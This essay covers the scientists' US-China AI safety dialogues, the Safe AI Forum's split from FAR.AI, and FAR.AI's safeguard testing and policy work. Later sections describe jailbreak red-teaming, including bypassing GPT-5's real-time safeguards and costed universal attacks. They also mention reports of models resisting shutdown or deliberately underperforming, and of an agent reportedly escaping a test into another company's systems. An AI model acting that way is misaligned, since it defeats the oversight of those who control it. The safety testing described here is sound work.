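Ya-Qin Zhang made the boldest claim for the dialogues' influence in FAR.AI's press release on Venice, *Scientists Call for Global AI Safety Preparedness to Avert Catastrophic Risks* (2024). Zhang said that many governments, including China's, had used the dialogues' statements as a "critical and credible source" when forming policy. But Zhang is one of the four conveners and did not name any of the policies.

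The dialogues had a far better route to influencing the Chinese government than the American one. The scientists clearly had access to Chinese officials. They met senior ones in Beijing and Shanghai, and Fu and Xue have close ties to the government. There is much less evidence of access to American officials, and the organisers' accounts of the Beijing, Venice and Shanghai dialogues do not name any serving US officials.

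There is also good evidence that the wording of the IDAIS statements spread. In February 2025 a group of Chinese institutions launched the China AI Safety and Development Association (CnAISDA), which presents itself as China's counterpart to the British and American AI safety institutes. *How Some of China's Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety Institute* (Singer, Elmgren and Guest, 2025) reproduces a document from the launch event in which several phrases closely resemble those statements.

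| IDAIS statements, 2024 | CnAISDA document, February 2025 |
|---|---|
| "scientific consensus on risks and red lines" (Venice) | "scientific consensus in terms of risks and red lines" |
| "set early-warning thresholds" (Venice) | "set early warning thresholds" |
| "stem distribution and operation of dangerous models" (Beijing) | "curb the proliferation and operation of dangerous models" |

The last match is even closer in Chinese, where the CnAISDA document has the word for "distribution". But the Chinese version mentions only early warning and not thresholds, which would be the more demanding commitment. Yao and Xue probably brought the language with them, since they helped to build CnAISDA and their institutes hosted its launch. That is still a kind of influence, and Guest and Heide had expected dialogues to work this way, but CnAISDA's exact relationship to the Chinese government is unclear.

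It is unclear whether the dialogues changed policy. Singer and colleagues, writing for the Carnegie Endowment, gave most of the credit for CnAISDA to other events. They thought the Bletchley summit and a 2023 statement on extinction risk from the Center for AI Safety, an American non-profit, had helped to make AI safety a respectable policy subject in China. The founding of the British and American institutes then gave Chinese experts a model to copy. The Ditchley Park statement plays a small part in their account. Singer and colleagues had no obvious reason to play the dialogues down, since Guest and Heide had written the 2023 case for such meetings and Carnegie's president, Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, signed the Venice statement.

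They also found little change in China's domestic rules. As of June 2025, CnAISDA appeared to have no staff or budget of its own and did not test models. Singer and colleagues thought that the government supported it largely to gain a place in international discussions, and that the experts behind it held a minority position in Chinese AI policy.

Zhipu AI was the only Chinese company to sign the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at the Seoul summit in May 2024, promising to publish a safety framework. Its chief executive had signed the Beijing red lines two months earlier. 01.AI, whose founder had met the scientists in Beijing, signed the commitments in 2025, as did MiniMax. These signatures may be the dialogues' most direct effect on anyone's behaviour, but companies that want international contacts would be more likely both to attend such meetings and to sign such commitments.

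By 2026 Chinese leaders were speaking more plainly about losing control of AI. *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026), by the American advocacy group MIRI, collects examples. In July President Xi Jinping called for measures to "forestall loss of control". In September China's main standards body for cybersecurity and AI warned that self-improving AI might develop beyond human control, and discussed industry reports of models that resist shutdown or deliberately underperform in tests. The scientists in Beijing and Shanghai had the same worries.

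They have other plausible sources. Xi also said that AI should always remain under human control, a formula that China's science ministry had adopted in 2021, two years before the first dialogue. The standards body was citing industry reports. *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (Tanner, Kerry and colleagues, 2026) describes a discussion that Brookings, the Washington think tank, helped to organise in July 2026. Participants observed that Chinese AI law contains the risk categories of the International AI Safety Report, a scientific review that Bengio chairs and on which Ya-Qin Zhang and Yi Zeng also advised. Because the same few people work through so many channels, it is very hard to tell which one persuaded an official.

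A law or official document that cited an IDAIS statement would be much better evidence, but neither Singer and colleagues nor Tanner and colleagues identify one. MIRI, which had every reason to include encouraging signs, listed two open letters that Zeng had signed but none of the IDAIS statements. Interest outside government is easier to find. The World Economic Forum (2025) cited the Beijing statement in an article on red lines for AI, and the separate *Global Call for AI Red Lines* asks governments to agree on "clear and verifiable red lines", much as the Shanghai signatories had.

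### The governments' own talks

The United States and China held an official dialogue on AI in May 2024 and then, according to Xiao, none for more than two years. The scientists' dialogues in Venice, Shanghai and London all took place in that gap, so they at least kept some senior scientists talking while the governments were not. In November 2024 Xi and President Biden agreed that AI should not control nuclear weapons. This was the only firm limit the two presidents accepted in this period, and it was not on the scientists' list.

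Relations then worsened in other ways. In August 2026, Tanner and colleagues described two rival groupings. Twenty-nine countries had signed an agreement to establish China's World AI Cooperation Organization, and 24 signatories had joined Pax Silica, an American-led initiative to secure supplies of chips and critical minerals. Participants in the Brookings discussion feared that the two groupings would split AI governance into blocs, and doubted that the United Nations would achieve much that autumn unless Washington and Beijing first cooperated on specific problems.

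The following month, during Xi's state visit to Washington, the two governments agreed to set up a regular dialogue on AI and a channel for reporting AI incidents, as Xinhua's *Urgent* (2026) reported. The White House called it the "Super Intelligence Dialogue", and Berkowitz's *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026) also used that name. "Super intelligence" is President Trump's preferred term for AI, so the name does not limit the talks to machines cleverer than people. The Chinese government's version uses "AI" throughout, as the quotations in ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) show.

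The incident channel is the official policy closest to what the scientists had proposed. In Venice they had asked for incident reporting, and in London they had asked leading AI countries to share threat information. But *U.S. and China propose AI risk notification mechanism ahead of Trump-Xi talks* (Sedensky, 2026), published shortly before the visit, described the American plan as a system of alerts about threats to national security, and the governments had more immediate reasons to want a channel. Xiao mentioned a recent case in which an OpenAI agent reportedly escaped from a test into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and a Chinese open-source model helped to contain it.

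The agreement includes nothing else from the Venice programme. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in November that the two sides would exchange practices for testing models before release, but he made no commitment to slow development, according to ChinaTechNews' *US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent on AI race with China* (2026). As of 17 November, the next round of talks had not yet taken place, and neither government had said publicly who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert (EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026)).

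### Objections to the dialogues

One objection is that the participants represent very few people. IDAIS lists the signatories in Beijing, Venice and Shanghai under institutions that are all in China, Singapore, North America or Europe, and many of the same names recur. A broader group might have chosen other priorities. When the United Nations consulted widely before its own AI dialogue in July 2026, governments put help for countries with less AI capacity first, while most other groups put safety first. The Beijing signatories did ask for broad access to the benefits of AI and for inclusive international institutions. The London group answered the objection more directly, saying that the United States and China have a particular responsibility because they lead in developing the technology. That justifies starting with those two countries, but not describing the result as the view of the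 world's scientists.

Gardels defended the format by arguing that "disinterested scientists" who understand AI from the inside can counterbalance companies and security agencies. SAIF says it takes no money from corporate AI labs, which supports his description, but "disinterested" is too strong for a group that has included the head of Zhipu AI and an Anthropic employee. Including them is useful for a different reason, because a red line means little if the people building the systems have never agreed to it.

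A second complaint is that the statements are not binding. The signatories saw this problem, and in London they asked for a legal compact. Singer and colleagues defended informal exchange more generally, arguing that ideas each country adopts for its own reasons may last longer than a rigid international framework that suits neither. Their main example is the domestic version of the Seoul commitments that 17 Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Alibaba and Tencent, later signed. But a company can abandon a voluntary promise when keeping it becomes expensive, which is when the promise would matter most for the most dangerous systems.

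American critics of technical contact with China worry most about helping a rival, because research that makes AI safer can also make it more useful, including to an army. Members of Congress have proposed restrictions on joint AI research, and the US government has since put BAAI, the co-host in Beijing, on its Entity List, which restricts American exports to listed organisations. In *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests* (Chow, 2026), former officials argue that safety talks give Washington valuable insight into China's progress and weaknesses. They were discussing official talks, and the argument works equally well for Beijing. The better reply for IDAIS is that its published proposals are mostly about testing, oversight and defence, and that the London signatories explicitly asked that defensive biological research avoid advancing offensive capabilities. This does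 not rule out leaks in private conversation.

The suspicion also hurts the people who attend. Xiao warned that Chinese and American researchers had fewer and fewer opportunities to meet, and that some feared trouble with future travel or academic exchanges. Xiao recommended meeting online or in third countries, which SAIF had already tried in Venice and London.

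## The Safe AI Forum's separation and FAR.AI's own work since

Heide and McGurk founded SAIF in late 2023, soon after the meeting at Ditchley Park, as a project under FAR.AI's fiscal sponsorship. McGurk had led an engineering team at Meta and worked as a technology consultant at Deloitte, according to a FAR.AI profile, *Conor McGurk*. FAR.AI held the project's money and, as it wrote in *Safe AI Forum Spins Out From FAR.AI* (2025), gave the founders "institutional and strategic expertise" while they built their team.

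In the same announcement, FAR.AI said it had always intended the arrangement to be temporary. The claim is retrospective but easy to believe, because new projects often use a sponsor until they have charitable status, as FAR.AI itself had done.

FAR.AI has given two dates for the separation. Its page on the dialogues puts it in the second half of 2024, but on 1 May 2025 FAR.AI announced that the transition was complete. In December 2024 FAR.AI still described SAIF as a project it sponsored, and *Fynn Heide*, a profile on a Singapore government website, described SAIF the same way in late April 2025. The two dates probably mark the beginning and end of one process. The teams began transferring SAIF's activities only once it had charitable status, so SAIF may have obtained that status in late 2024 and taken over the last of its work the following spring.

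Donors could then support SAIF directly. The Packard Foundation's *SAFE Artificial Intelligence Forum Institute* lists grants of $300,000 in 2025 and $150,000 in 2026 for the dialogues. SAIF kept one formal tie to FAR.AI because Gleave, who heads FAR.AI, joined SAIF's board to provide continuity and advice. Gleave serves in a personal capacity, not as FAR.AI's representative.

SAIF also does research on AI governance, advises other non-profits and runs workshops. One of its research projects, *Bare Minimum Mitigations for Autonomous AI Development* (2025), followed up the Beijing red line against AI systems improving themselves without human approval. It points out that it is unclear what would count as meaningful approval, and recommends four minimum safeguards. SAIF's staff also take part in other international work. The Singapore AI Safety Institute's *Singapore Consensus 2026* (2026)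 lists Saad Siddiqui of SAIF alongside people from ByteDance, Meta, Microsoft and Korea's AI safety institute.

### From Venice to Washington

Gleave had featured the dialogues most prominently in FAR.AI's review of 2024. The review took its headline, *AI Safety as a Global Public Good* (2024), from the Venice statement, and Gleave wrote that FAR.AI was "at the forefront" of encouraging technical collaboration between countries. The rest of the review was mostly about FAR.AI's other work. It had released 12 papers that year, including the study of defences for Go programs, and had held alignment workshops in Vienna and the San Francisco Bay Area. It was recruiting research scientists, a personnel specialist and a business analyst, but nobody to work on diplomacy.

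After SAIF left, FAR.AI turned to American policymakers. On 31 May and 1 June 2025 it brought more than 150 technical experts, researchers and policymakers to Washington for a conference on technical innovations for AI policy. Its partners were the Foundation for American Innovation, the Center for a New American Security and the RAND Corporation. According to *FAR.AI Launches Inaugural Technical Innovations for AI Policy Conference* (2025), the subjects included safety testing, data-centre security, export controls on chips and national defence. Congressman Bill Foster proposed requiring chips to verify their location, to make smuggling harder.

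The separation meant that different organisations hosted this conference and the dialogues, which made it easier for each to keep the trust of the people it most needed to reach. The United States aims its chip controls mainly at China, and Chinese scientists might hesitate to accept an invitation from a group that also holds meetings on enforcing them. Some members of Congress distrust technical contact with China. FAR.AI has never given these concerns as a reason for the separation, and both teams had started on the transfer well before the conference.

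FAR.AI also became much larger. In *FAR.AI Secures Over $30 Million in Multi-Funder Support* (2026), it reported the commitments it had received during 2025 and four uses for them:

- It would grow from 15 researchers to more than 30 within a year.
- A new technical governance team would work with policymakers and AI safety institutes in Britain, the United States and the European Union, partly on ways to verify developers' claims about safety.
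- Fellowships and internships would support more than 20 people a year.
- The alignment workshops would increase from two a year to three and reach new regions, including Asia.

Only the second of these was mainly about policy. A few months earlier, FAR.AI had said that its existing donors did not fully cover technical governance, and had listed that work among the areas where it could use up to $4 million more a year. So the money is not a sign that donors were paying FAR.AI to leave research for policy.

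The workshops had grown too, drawing more than 300 people to San Diego in December 2025 and more than 200 to London the following March. *Seoul Alignment Workshop 2026* (2026) describes a meeting of nearly 200 people on 6 July, with speakers from Alibaba, Tsinghua and Fudan University as well as OpenAI. Isabella Duan of SAIF moderated a panel on governance with people from the EU's AI Office and the British and Korean safety institutes. FAR.AI had therefore kept up some contact between Chinese and Western researchers, but at a technical workshop whose participants didn't have to agree on a joint statement.

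### How testing led to governments

In its Go research, FAR.AI looked for hidden weaknesses in a program that seemed unbeatable. Its researchers now look for weaknesses in the safeguards of language models, checking whether a determined person could get a model to help with a serious crime. FAR.AI could offer this testing to developers and, increasingly, governments.

In 2025 FAR.AI tested GPT-5 for OpenAI before its release. The new safeguards were stronger than those of earlier OpenAI models, but the testers still got past all the real-time ones, as FAR.AI reported in *Scaling Our Impact, Accelerating Critical Research* (2025). OpenAI fixed that weakness before releasing the model. FAR.AI also found that many leading models would try to persuade users of extremist ideas when simply asked to. It told Google, OpenAI and Anthropic, and later versions of their models did this far less often,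 with drops of more than 50 percentage points in some cases.

The improvement at Google did not last. Gemini 3 Pro complied with about 90 per cent of requests for extreme persuasion, whereas Gemini 3.1 Pro and recent models from OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI complied with almost none, according to *Technical Innovations for AI Policy 2026* (2026). Kellin Pelrine, who had beaten a Go program by hand and now leads much of FAR.AI's testing, spoke at the second Washington conference in March 2026, which drew more than 200 people. He argued that every leading company had shown it could solve the problem, but that companies were not doing so consistently and did not always catch failures before release. This is more useful to a policymaker than a general warning about AI because it identifies a specific failure that testing before release could have caught.

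The European Commission's AI Office has gone further and hired FAR.AI, under a three-year contract, to lead a consortium studying whether AI could help people make or use chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. The other main members are SecureBio, which specialises in biological threats, and SaferAI, which works on governance and risk modelling. According to *FAR.AI Selected to Lead EU AI Act CBRN Risk Consortium* (2026), the consortium will work out with the AI Office how such harm might happen and what level of risk should cause concern, develop tests, try to defeat models' safeguards and brief the Commission regularly. The AI Office will use this technical research to enforce the EU AI Act.

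In July 2026, FAR.AI published a ranking of safeguards, its most direct attempt to turn testing into policy. Its researchers ran about 1,500 attacks against four leading models. They counted an attack as universal if it worked on at least three quarters of the harmful requests in one field, such as chemical weapons or hacking. They also estimated how much an attacker using FAR.AI's software would have to spend to find a universal attack.

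FAR.AI's *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) reported that finding a universal attack cost under $300 for Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. The researchers found no such attack on Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol, and estimated that finding one would cost more than $14,000. FAR.AI also set out a minimum standard based only on defences that some developers already use. It suggested that governments could require the standard when buying AI systems, refer to it in talks with other countries, and use the results to decide which models to test most closely.

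Anka Reuel of Stanford told the second Washington conference that many tests of AI agents fail to support the policy decisions people base on them, because they do not measure what those decisions depend on. FAR.AI's ranking is good evidence that the two weaker models lacked defences their competitors had. It is much weaker evidence that the other two are secure, because the researchers left out attackers who adjust their approach after each refusal. Attackers of this kind had got past the repaired Go programs. FAR.AI acknowledges the limit and calls the standard a floor.

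The results fit a large change in Gleave's views since 2023, when FAR.AI's researchers doubted that anyone would solve robustness in time. In The Cognitive Revolution's interview *Is Offense or Defense Dominant?*, Gleave discussed the ranking and said he had spent a decade expecting attackers to keep the advantage, but it now looked as though defenders could win, at least in stopping language models from giving detailed help with harmful requests. For an attack to succeed, the model has to understand what the attacker wants and keep helping through a long answer without any monitor noticing, which gives the defender many chances to intervene.

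When nobody knows how to defend a system, the obvious response is more research, but when some companies have good defences that others have not adopted, the problem is partly incentives, which governments can change. FAR.AI's early work lacked this link between robustness and policy. Gleave said that when FAR.AI reports a serious flaw, one developer may treat it as an emergency while another replies that fixing it is "not on our roadmap".

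Chinese companies develop most open-weight models. FAR.AI left these models out of the first ranking while it worked out a fair standard for them, but Gleave said it had never needed more than a few hours to break one. Gleave expected that if every American company adopted the best safeguards, people who wanted to misuse AI would switch to open-weight models, so the United States could not solve the problem alone. Gleave thought China and the United States could plausibly adopt common safety standards and enforce them through access to each other's markets, but did not think a joint pause in development was plausible. The scientists in Beijing had proposed a similar use of market access in 2024. Gleave now supported the idea with a technical argument that FAR.AI had not offered when it organised the first dialogue.

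### The case for doing everything, and its costs

Gleave explained the overall strategy in September 2025 in *Full-Stack AI Safety*, an interview with Nathan Labenz on his podcast, The Cognitive Revolution. Before a good safety idea protects anyone, someone has to discover it, other researchers have to develop it, and someone has to show that it works on large models. Companies then have to adopt it, and governments may have to encourage or require them to. Gleave thought most non-profits worked on one of these stages and expected others to take over, but often "the baton just gets dropped".

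The example was FAR.AI's research on using lie detectors to train more honest models. FAR.AI would test the method on some of the largest open-weight models and try hard to make it fail. If it held up, FAR.AI would release the improved models, use its events and policy staff to persuade developers to adopt the method, and then ask governments to include it in their guidelines. Governments would only have to require a method at least as good as this one. On its current "About" page, FAR.AI gives the same reasoning more briefly, saying that it aims to close the gap between research and adoption.

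The new account explains FAR.AI's mixture of activities better than the December 2023 post did, because events were now a way to get FAR.AI's findings used as well as to recruit people to the field. It still fits the International Dialogues poorly, because the scientists in Beijing and Venice were not trying to spread a safety technique that FAR.AI had developed.

Taking on so many kinds of work gives FAR.AI more chances to do some of it badly. Gleave acknowledged that specialised organisations can be much more focused, and said he would welcome more competitors so that FAR.AI did not "have to do so many different things". Working with partners reduces the problem. In the EU project, for instance, SecureBio supplies the biological expertise. But FAR.AI keeps adding new work, and in 2026 it began a $2 million grant programme for research on making open-weight models safer. A funder that also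 does research may favour approaches close to its own, even with good intentions.

Conflicts between roles are harder to deal with. Labenz asked whether FAR.AI might one day act as a private regulator, and Gleave was open to the idea. But he said FAR.AI was on good terms with companies and governments because it had no "hard power" and was "not overseeing anyone", and that it would lose some of its ability to bring people together if it became a regulator.

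Since then FAR.AI has moved closer to oversight. It now assesses models for a regulator that can impose fines, and it publicly ranks companies whose staff it invites to workshops, though it cannot itself fine a company or block a release. Developers may become less willing to speak openly at those events, and they can be guarded even without that pressure. At a FAR.AI workshop on monitoring how models reason, someone proposed that companies notify one another before training models whose reasoning people cannot read. Some participants objected that even this might reveal trade secrets. Gleave concluded that a third party would probably be needed, but one that also publishes rankings may find it harder to win developers' trust.

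FAR.AI's funding is another possible source of conflict. One of its funders, the AI Safety Fund, is supported by the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members include Google, OpenAI and Anthropic. FAR.AI argues that having several funders helps protect its independence. The ranking partly supports this, since Google's model did badly. But the two models that did best came from other members of the forum, so FAR.AI has good reason to publish its methods in enough detail for outsiders to check them.

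There is also a risk that everyone adopts one organisation's idea of safety. In Seoul, Gleave called for a technical standard that would give more than 99 per cent confidence in a system's safety, and for every developer to adopt it. On the governance panel, Stephen Casper of Harvard worried that countries were settling on a few models of regulation too quickly. Lisa Soder of the EU AI Office, speaking personally, warned that demands for identical rules could crowd out experiments that would show which rules work. FAR.AI's minimum standard is less open to this objection than Gleave's larger goal, because developers can meet the minimum in different ways and regulators can ask for more.

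Gleave suggested resolving the conflict between oversight and convening by moving either the regulatory work or the events into a separate organisation. FAR.AI had already done something similar with SAIF. In July 2026, five months after announcing the EU contract, FAR.AI was still running the alignment workshops itself.
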